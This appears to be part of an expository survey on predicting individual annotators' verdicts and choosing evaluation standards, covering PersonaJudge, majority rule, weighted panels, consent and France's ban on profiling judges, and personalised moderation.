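Unlike the studies of annotator models described earlier, PersEval also tests predictions for newcomers, people other than those who supplied most of the training data. On DICES, a RoBERTa model with no information about the newcomers had an average per-person F1 of 0.311. Adding demographics raised this to 0.391, while adding an identifier and a few of each newcomer's own verdicts to the training data instead raised it to 0.424. On irony, demographics lowered the average slightly, from 0.538 to 0.527, so they aren't a reliable substitute for a person's verdicts.

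The scores by trait can hide gaps between groups. PersEval calculates an F1 for each group and then averages the groups within a category such as gender. This gives a small group as much weight as a large one, but a model with an F1 of 0.70 for men and 0.40 for women gets a gender score of 0.55, the same as a model that scores 0.55 for both.

A group score can also be based on very few people. HS-Brexit has six contributors, and its average by person equals its average by group in every test that used group information. This would happen if the test set contained one person from each group, in which case each group score would describe only that person's verdicts.

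### PersonaJudge's predictions of dissent

*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a language model can predict when a particular person will disagree with the consensus. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses. They picked the more helpful response in one set of 700 conversations and the less harmful one in another set of 700, or stayed neutral. Three people judged each pair, and each annotator judged 100 pairs in a set.

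The researchers also recorded what each annotator clicked on and how long they looked at it. Afterwards, the annotators watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud.

For each person, 40 judgments were available as examples and the other 60 were used for testing. PersonaJudge puts one to eight of the examples in a prompt, with or without the explanations and click records. It first asks the model whether this person would have a preference. If the model answers yes, a second prompt asks which response they would prefer. He et al. tested four models, all now old, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

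Accuracy averaged 48.0% on harmlessness and 51.0% on helpfulness across all combinations of model and prompt, compared with 45.2% and 49.6% for the same models without any examples. Explanations helped most, but they took about five times as long per pair to collect as click records, which often made predictions worse.

The gains were larger for some of the people whom the models had predicted worst. On harmlessness, Amazon's Nova Premier got 5% of one person's verdicts right without examples, and an average of 40% with them. Its lowest accuracy for any of the 21 annotators rose from 5% to 34%, while its average accuracy rose only from 43% to 47%. Its accuracy fell for several people whom it had already predicted well.

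To study dissent, He and colleagues took the majority of the three human verdicts as the consensus and left out pairs on which all three verdicts differed. People departed from the consensus in 20.2% of harmlessness verdicts and 23.3% of helpfulness verdicts. The last column of the table shows the expected score from choosing among the three answers at random.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Random choice |
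|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent recall | 36.7% | 36.0% | 33.3% |
| Lift | 0.117 | 0.147 | 0 |
| Right direction, when PersonaJudge and the person both departed from the consensus | 61.7% | 63.2% | 50% |

Random choice gets a third of the dissents right, only about three percentage points below PersonaJudge. He et al. emphasise a different comparison, that always predicting the consensus would get none of them right. The lift and the direction are better evidence, because random choice gains nothing on either.

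The published figures also imply that PersonaJudge often predicted dissent where there was none. On harmlessness, it departed from the consensus in about 60% of the cases where the person dissented and 48% of the cases where the person agreed. Because agreement is much more common, only about 24% of the dissents it predicted were real, compared with 20% if it had picked verdicts at random. On helpfulness, about 29% were real, compared with about 23% for random picks.

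Even the lift doesn't prove that the model learned about individuals. Every dissent in this test comes from a case that split 2–1, whereas many of the agreeing verdicts come from unanimous cases. A model may depart from the consensus more often on split cases because the two responses are hard to compare. About 61% of the harmlessness cases with a consensus were split. A method with no information about any individual would have a lift of about 0.12 if it departed from the consensus on 60% of the split cases and 36% of the unanimous ones. The direction could also be above 50% without any such information, because one alternative may be more plausible to everybody.

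Comparing people within the same split case would control for how difficult the case is. If the method predicts dissent more often for the person who dissented than for the two who didn't, difficulty can't explain the difference.

Another test by He and colleagues suggests that PersonaJudge's predictions draw on personal information. They scored each person's verdicts against predictions that PersonaJudge had made from other people's examples. Predictions made from the person's own examples were more accurate, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the advantage was absent with one example but reached about four points with eight.

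PersonaJudge still only roughly matched the much simpler method of always predicting a person's own most common answer. It was 1.9 points less accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The best of the 64 combinations of model and prompt reached 58.1% and 55.8%, but with that many combinations, some would have looked good by chance.

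Always predicting the consensus would have been 79.8% accurate on harmlessness, compared with 49.0% for PersonaJudge on the same cases. This is not a fair comparison of forecasts, because the consensus is calculated from the verdicts being predicted, including the person's own. Like Method 1, the consensus rule scores well but gets every dissent wrong.

### When several answers have majority support

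A single winning answer can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge chatbot responses to questions about topics such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three responses to each question and could accept as many as they liked.

On 85 of the 107 questions, more than one response had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three people accepted it. Choosing a single winner would have discarded the others. For example, on a question about using Malay in a private company, the winning response gave practical workplace advice, but two of the three people also accepted a response that explained the tension between national identity and business communication.

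If researchers score a method against the winner alone, they count the second response as an error even though most people accept it. This can change the overall ranking substantially. The first response won on 57 questions and the third on only 14, but the first had majority support on 79 questions and the third on 73. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 questions had no unique winner.

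This can hurt a minority more than the majority. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev accept response A, while Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve accept response B. Each response has four supporters. If the tie-breaking rule always picks A, then whenever the group splits this way, Eve gets a response she rejects.

People accepted 65% of the responses they judged. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the questions would have had at least two responses with majority support, close to the 79% observed. That figure shows how often picking a single winner discards a response with majority support, but it doesn't show that a shared outlook led people to accept the same responses.

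Chua and colleagues also checked whether some participants were accepting responses indiscriminately. The number of responses a person accepted was only weakly correlated with how often they agreed with the majority (r = −0.09), but with only 20 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. The reasons participants wrote are more persuasive, although only a selection was published.

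A forum can avoid the loss by asking people to judge each possible answer separately and scoring predictions of those judgments person by person. It can then count how many people would reject every answer the method recommends.

### Separating dissent from carelessness

All these measures treat every recorded dissent as a real difference in judgment, but a method shouldn't score higher for reproducing a contributor's misunderstanding. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that some disagreement comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and proposes keeping disagreement only where people have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences.

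Oesterling and colleagues found this problem in DICES. The instructions asked people to judge only the chatbot's response, but some called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the chatbot responded safely. Others thought a chatbot shouldn't just change the subject after a harmful statement, which is a reasonable view on a point the instructions left open. Both kinds of dissent are systematic, so a model can learn to predict both. High dissent recall doesn't show which kind a model is predicting, but reading the rules it has learned about a person may.

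In HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, contributors highlight the words that justify their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used these highlights to test whether people who disagreed about a post had misread it. It measured the overlap between each pair of contributors by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.770).

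If the disagreements came mostly from people overlooking part of the post, those who disagreed should have highlighted noticeably different words. They didn't, so careless reading is unlikely to be the general explanation. Some people may still have read carefully and then clicked the wrong label, or understood the label "offensive" differently. On disputed posts, the three models in the study matched the majority about 70% of the time, so they mostly disagreed with the minority.

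Statistical methods for finding unreliable contributors can make the problem worse if they treat consensus as correct. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead estimates contributors' competence while allowing subpopulations to have different correct answers. This can protect a view shared by a recorded group, but someone like Eve may not belong to a recorded group that shares her view.

Asking Eve again tests this more directly. In the earlier example of her inconsistency, half of her recorded dissents were accidental, so a model that predicted all her settled views would have a dissent recall of only 50%. If the forum counted only the dissents she repeated, the model's recall would be 90%.

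He and colleagues didn't ask their annotators to judge any pairs again after a delay, so nobody knows how many of the dissents that PersonaJudge missed were stable. A follow-up should have annotators judge again both the pairs on which they dissented and some on which they agreed with the majority, because anyone who agreed by mistake has a dissenting view that the first round didn't record.

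## Arguments over whose verdict should be the standard

Asking Eve the same question twice can show which of her dissents are stable, but the forum still has to decide whether a method should get credit for predicting them. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz want datasets to keep each contributor's own verdict. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended majority decisions in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning so that someone must openly choose whose voices count. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that people's preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave but not the final standard. Much of this disagreement is about what the predictions are for.

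### Each contributor's own verdict

A method that predicts Eve's future verdicts from her past ones extends her judgment, so only her verdicts can show whether it does so correctly. What most people think of a comment isn't evidence either way. This argument doesn't apply to every method. Case Law Grounding, for example, extends a community's past decisions, so scoring it against Eve's verdicts would test it on a task it wasn't designed for.

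Storing individual verdicts also lets the forum decide later how to combine them. It can compute the majority, the soft label or any weighted result from the five verdicts on a comment. If it stores only "remove", it would have to ask the five people again to find out who wanted to keep the comment.

That is a good reason to store individual verdicts, even for a forum that intends to act on majorities, but a weaker reason to score only against individual verdicts, because predictions contain errors. As in the earlier example of 3–2 votes, a method can predict 80% of individual verdicts correctly and still get every majority wrong.

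The obvious objection to scoring against individual judges is that it requires many more verdicts. If a forum has 5,000 members and wants 20 verdicts from each, it has to collect 100,000. Majority verdicts on 1,000 comments, with five people judging each, take only 5,000. Twenty verdicts per person may not be enough, since the best system on the LeWiDi irony data had an average of 120 per person to learn from and did barely better than predicting the most common answer.

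Halpern and colleagues describe how personalised systems need only a little data from each person. The systems learn a few common patterns of preference from everybody's data, then use a handful of Eve's answers to estimate her mix of those patterns. Most of the information such a system uses to model Eve therefore comes from other people.

Noise is a less serious objection. Eve's slips lower a method's score, but the forum can measure them by asking her again, and a small panel's majority verdict is noisy too.

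False attribution is harder to deal with. A wrong prediction about Eve attributes to her a view she doesn't hold, rather than just getting a statistic about a majority wrong. At 75% accuracy, this happens on 250 of every 1,000 comments. The error rate can be much higher when the prediction is that she disagrees with everyone else. On harmlessness, roughly three quarters of the dissents that PersonaJudge predicted were false.

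But this is an argument against publishing or acting on such predictions, not against using individual verdicts as the target. The forum would discover the false attributions by scoring the predictions against Eve's own verdicts.

### The majority's verdict

Waldron starts from situations where people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. A comment on a shared forum, for example, either stays up or comes down for everyone. If the forum waits until Ana and Dev agree, the comment stays up in the meantime, which is what Dev wanted. An equal vote settles the matter without anyone having to decide whose values are better.

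The mathematician Kenneth May gave this idea a precise form in 1952. He proved that with two options, majority rule is the only procedure that

- gives a result for every possible set of votes, counting a tie as a result;
- treats all voters alike;
- treats both options alike;
- breaks a tie if one voter moves towards either option.

A forum may have good reasons to reject one of these conditions. If it thinks wrongly removing a comment is worse than wrongly keeping one, it might remove comments only when two thirds of the panel agree. Every vote still counts equally, but the simple majority is no longer the right target, because the forum wouldn't act on it.

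The more general problem is that giving each judge an equal vote is fair only to the people who get to judge. Suppose 60% of a forum's members are newcomers, and 40% of newcomers and 75% of long-standing members would remove a certain comment. Overall, 54% of members want it removed. But if newcomers make up 80% of the volunteers who judge comments, only 47% of the volunteers will say "remove". Recruiting more volunteers in the same way makes it more likely that their majority verdict will differ from that of the members.

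Halpern and colleagues point out that a model trained on human feedback has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people outside the sample. Holding back some of the volunteers' verdicts tests only how well a method extends their judgments to new cases, not how well it generalises to other people.

The forum could correct the imbalance by counting each newcomer's vote as 0.75 and each long-standing member's as 2, which restores the 60–40 mix. So even someone who believes in one person, one vote may need a weighted target.

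### When a majority is likely to be right

Another argument for majorities, besides fairness, is that they are good at finding the truth. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument in 1785. His *jury theorem* applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then a majority of a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to be right than a majority of a smaller one. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100%.

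To see why, start with an odd number of voters, n = 2m + 1, and add two more. They can change the result only if the first group was one vote away from the opposite outcome. If the wrong answer was ahead by one, both newcomers must be right to reverse it. If the right answer was ahead by one, both must be wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

gain = C × pᵐ⁺¹ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1)

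where C is the number of ways to choose m people out of n. Everything in the formula is positive except possibly the last factor, so the majority improves if p is above one half and gets worse if p is below it. With p at 0.6, going from three voters to five raises the probability from about 65% to 68%, and with 101 voters it is about 98%. With p at 0.4, 101 voters would be right only about 2% of the time.

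Independence matters as much as competence. Suppose 80% of comments are straightforward and each person has a 70% chance of judging them correctly, while the other 20% contain a misleading joke and each person has a 30% chance. A large panel will get nearly all the straightforward comments right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Its accuracy therefore levels off at about 80%, however many people join, even though people's average accuracy of 62% seems to satisfy Condorcet.

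The theorem fits a question such as whether a photo comes from the event its caption describes. It is much less clear that the theorem fits "should we remove this comment?", because that question may have no correct answer.

A forum could define the correct answer as whatever most of its members would say. Condorcet's jury theorem requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong, and under this definition a randomly chosen member always meets that condition. If 60% of members favor an answer, for example, a random member has a 60% chance of giving it. The theorem then shows only that larger random samples are more likely to match the majority of the membership, which is no reason to think the membership is wise.

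If the forum's members believe instead that there is a moral truth about the comment, they need evidence that they find it more often than chance. Comparing their verdicts with the majority's can't provide that evidence. With two possible answers, at least half of the verdicts on every case agree with the majority, so members will look competent on average even if they are all guessing. If nobody assumes a correct answer, the argument for majorities has to be based on fairness.

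### Weighted panels and who sets the weights

Equal votes can seem unfair when a decision affects people very unequally. Fleisig and colleagues focus on comments that attack a particular group. Members of that group may make up only a small part of the panel, so the majority could consist almost entirely of people the comment doesn't concern. Gordon and colleagues argue more broadly that every classifier trained on human labels already gives some people more influence than others, if only through who is recruited, and that it is better to make that choice deliberately and openly.

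There is also an accuracy argument for weights when a question does have a correct answer. If people's errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, each verdict from a person with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by p ÷ (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best weight for that person's vote is

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

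If one expert is 90% accurate and four laypeople are each 60% accurate, the expert's weight is 2.20 and the laypeople's weights total 1.62. The best rule is therefore to always follow the expert, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. A simple majority of the five would be right about 79% of the time. This formula weights people by accuracy, so it can't be used to weight them by how much a comment affects them.

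But whoever sets the weights can often decide the result. A united minority that makes up a share s of the panel beats a united majority once each minority vote counts for more than (1 − s) ÷ s majority votes. For Dev and Eve, who are two fifths of their panel, that threshold is only 1.5. For a tenth of the panel, it is 9. An operator who knows how people usually vote could pick the outcome first and then choose weights that produce it.

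Publishing the weights before anyone sees the cases would make this harder. The forum could also let the people concerned choose the weights, as participants did at the Pittsburgh food charity. But if they vote on the weights, somebody has to decide how much each of those votes counts. Who counts as "affected" is also open to argument, since removing a comment affects its author as well as the group it attacks. Members of that group may disagree with each other too.

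Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), finds a similar problem at an earlier stage. In the Case Repositories approach, experts choose which features of a case to vary. If no expert thinks of a feature, it never varies, so the public's verdicts can't show that it matters to anyone. Caputo, who has since begun working with the researchers behind the approach, argues that this narrows the range of views before the public gives any verdicts. He wants the public to deliberate about principles and about which similarities between cases are relevant.

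His proposal would spread the influence more widely, but somebody would still have to decide who takes part in the deliberation and when it ends.

### When people's verdicts are the wrong standard

All three standards treat some set of human verdicts as the correct answer. In a draft paper, Neuman objects that preferences can be inconsistent, depend on a question's wording, rest on misinformation, or reflect oppressive conditions that people have got used to. A population might strongly support a discriminatory policy, but that wouldn't make the policy just.

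Suppose Ben removes insults against one religion and keeps nearly identical insults against another. When someone shows him the two sets side by side, he is embarrassed and decides to treat them alike. A method scored against his original verdicts would have had to copy the double standard to get a perfect score, and would have lost points for treating the two religions alike.

Ben's change of mind is a small example of what the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. People compare their verdicts on particular cases with their general principles and adjust either one until the two fit. A forum could imitate this by showing contributors pairs of similar cases that they judged differently, along with arguments on both sides, and asking for a second verdict. It could then score a method against both the first and second verdicts.

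The second verdicts wouldn't necessarily be better, because people may give in to pressure or to whichever argument they read last. The forum would therefore need to vary the order of the arguments and ask again a few weeks later. Neuman suggests also checking whether a decision is still defensible if the groups involved swap identities, interests or relative size. This would catch Ben's double standard, but a rule that removed every criticism of any religion would pass.

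Abandoning people's verdicts altogether is difficult mainly because something has to replace them, and moral theories disagree too. Neuman discusses two attempts to reason impartially by imagining that you don't know who you will be in society. The economist John Harsanyi concluded that you should choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare, while Rawls gave priority to the worst off. If one policy gives two equal-sized groups 10 and 2 units of welfare and another gives them 5 and 4, Harsanyi's rule favors the first and Rawls's the second. Neuman also warns that a model whose answers always appeal to rights and inclusion may reflect a historically specific morality presented as neutral.

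A forum that wants to improve on its members' verdicts still needs to predict them accurately. Otherwise it can't tell whether its system departed from their views for a good reason or got them wrong. The forum can also let members overrule the system afterwards. Caputo notes that when the US Congress passes a law to overturn a court's decision, it in effect tells the courts that they extended earlier decisions wrongly. Members could likewise overturn the system's verdict on a comment, and the forum would add their correction to its file of past cases.

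### Consent, and France's ban on profiling judges

Someone who agrees to judge 20 comments hasn't obviously agreed to have a model predict their judgments of 20,000 more. This matters most when the predictions have consequences. In jury learning, for example, Eve's predicted vote could help remove a comment that she never saw and would have defended.

France has restricted such predictions for judges. Article 33 of its justice reform law (Journal officiel, 2019) forbids reusing the identity data of magistrates (judges and prosecutors) or court registry staff if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their real or supposed professional practices. Breaking the ban carries criminal penalties. The same article makes court decisions freely available online without the names of parties and third parties, but it removes a judge's name only if publishing it would threaten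 someone's safety or privacy.

The ban in Article 33 covers far more than prediction. A table comparing how often named judges side with tenants would also fall under it, because the table would analyse and compare their practices. The ban doesn't forbid predicting a court's decision from the facts of the case, so French law restricts work on individual judges but leaves much more room for work on outcomes. The difference is less clear when a single judge decides, because the court's decision is then that judge's own verdict. Article 33 also doesn't mention pseudonyms, which Zambrano used in his study of French custody rulings, so it's unclear from the text alone how far they help researchers comply.

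Some members of parliament challenged the ban before France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel. They argued that knowing more about judges' practices would make litigants more equal. The court upheld the ban in March 2019. It accepted that lawmakers wanted to prevent profiling that could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing a court strategically. Those reasons concern how the justice system works more than whether a judge consents, and the ban has no exception for judges who agree to be profiled.

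Publishing judges' names at all remains controversial. In *Amendement n° CL725*, which they later withdrew, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) pointed out that court proceedings are public by constitutional principle and that no European country then removed judges' names. Even their amendment would have barred people from reusing the names.

The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025) recommends removing judges' names before publication and keeping the ban on profiling them. The working group that wrote it, composed mainly of judges, prosecutors and law professors, supported removal almost unanimously. According to the group, legal publishers and technology companies seem to obey the ban, but anyone can profile judges online and nobody really checks. The evidence of harm is thin, since the group's hearings turned up only one confirmed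 incident linked to the online publication of decisions, in which other holidaymakers demanded that a judge on vacation explain his or her rulings. In the United States, by contrast, judges' names are always public and companies openly sell analyses of their behaviour.

The argument for allowing predictions about named people is weaker for forum members than for judges. A judge exercises public power, and a litigant has an interest in knowing how that judge tends to use it, whereas Eve only answered some questions about comments. The French worry about pressure also applies to her, because people may lobby or harass her if they learn that her predicted vote often decides close cases.

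A forum should therefore ask a judge for separate permission to store her verdicts, to predict new ones and to act on the predictions, and should let her see and correct what the model attributes to her. Removing her name may not hide her identity. For example, colleagues could probably recognise the three ArMIS contributors from their published descriptions. Publishing only totals doesn't always hide individual predictions either, since a predicted vote of 5–0 reveals all five.

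### A shared forum and one person's feed

Seventy of a forum's 100 members might prefer not to see a comment that contains a swear word, while the other 30 don't mind. If the forum needs one rule for everyone, hiding the comment gives 70 people what they want, and no other rule does better. The majority target is a sensible standard here, provided the forum has asked a representative group.

Now suppose the software can hide the comment from some members and show it to others. If an annotator model correctly predicts what 85% of members want, 85 of the 100 members get what they want. Personal filters satisfy more people than a shared rule whenever the model's accuracy about individuals is higher than the share of members in the majority. If 95 members would hide a comment and the model is still right about only 85, the shared rule satisfies ten more people.

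The forum could use the majority's verdict for lopsided comments and individual predictions for divided ones. But it has to measure individual accuracy on the divided comments separately, because an overall accuracy of 85% may come mostly from easy cases. If 70% of members want a comment hidden and the model predicts individual verdicts correctly only 65% of the time on such comments, hiding it from everyone is still better.

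For Eve's own feed, her own verdict is the natural target, but her late-night clicks may suggest a different verdict from the one she would give if someone asked her how she wants the feed to work. Halpern and colleagues also mention the concern that personalisation narrows what people read and reinforces their existing views, which has led some researchers to call for limits on it. A feed could predict Eve's preferences very accurately and still leave her worse informed.

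Personal filters don't work for some content. If a comment gives Dev's home address, hiding it from his feed doesn't protect him, because the danger comes from other people reading it. Dev's verdict should count for much more than that of someone who merely finds the comment interesting. Most people would go further and say the address has to come down even if 99 members vote to keep it. A method that predicted those 99 votes would have excellent fidelity to the majority, but the forum should still ignore its answer.

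Chatbots answer millions of people separately, so they don't have to give everyone the same response, but ordinary training can still push them towards a single response. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the chatbot gave each equally often before training. In the standard formula that Halpern and colleagues present, training multiplies the odds of A over B by (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^β, where β measures how strongly the developer optimises for the learned scores. With β at 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, matching people's preferences. With β at 10, it gives A about 98% of the time. A developer who wants the chatbot to reflect the range of people's views should compare its answers with the soft label, here 60/40, because a majority target would count the rise from 60% to 98% as an improvement.
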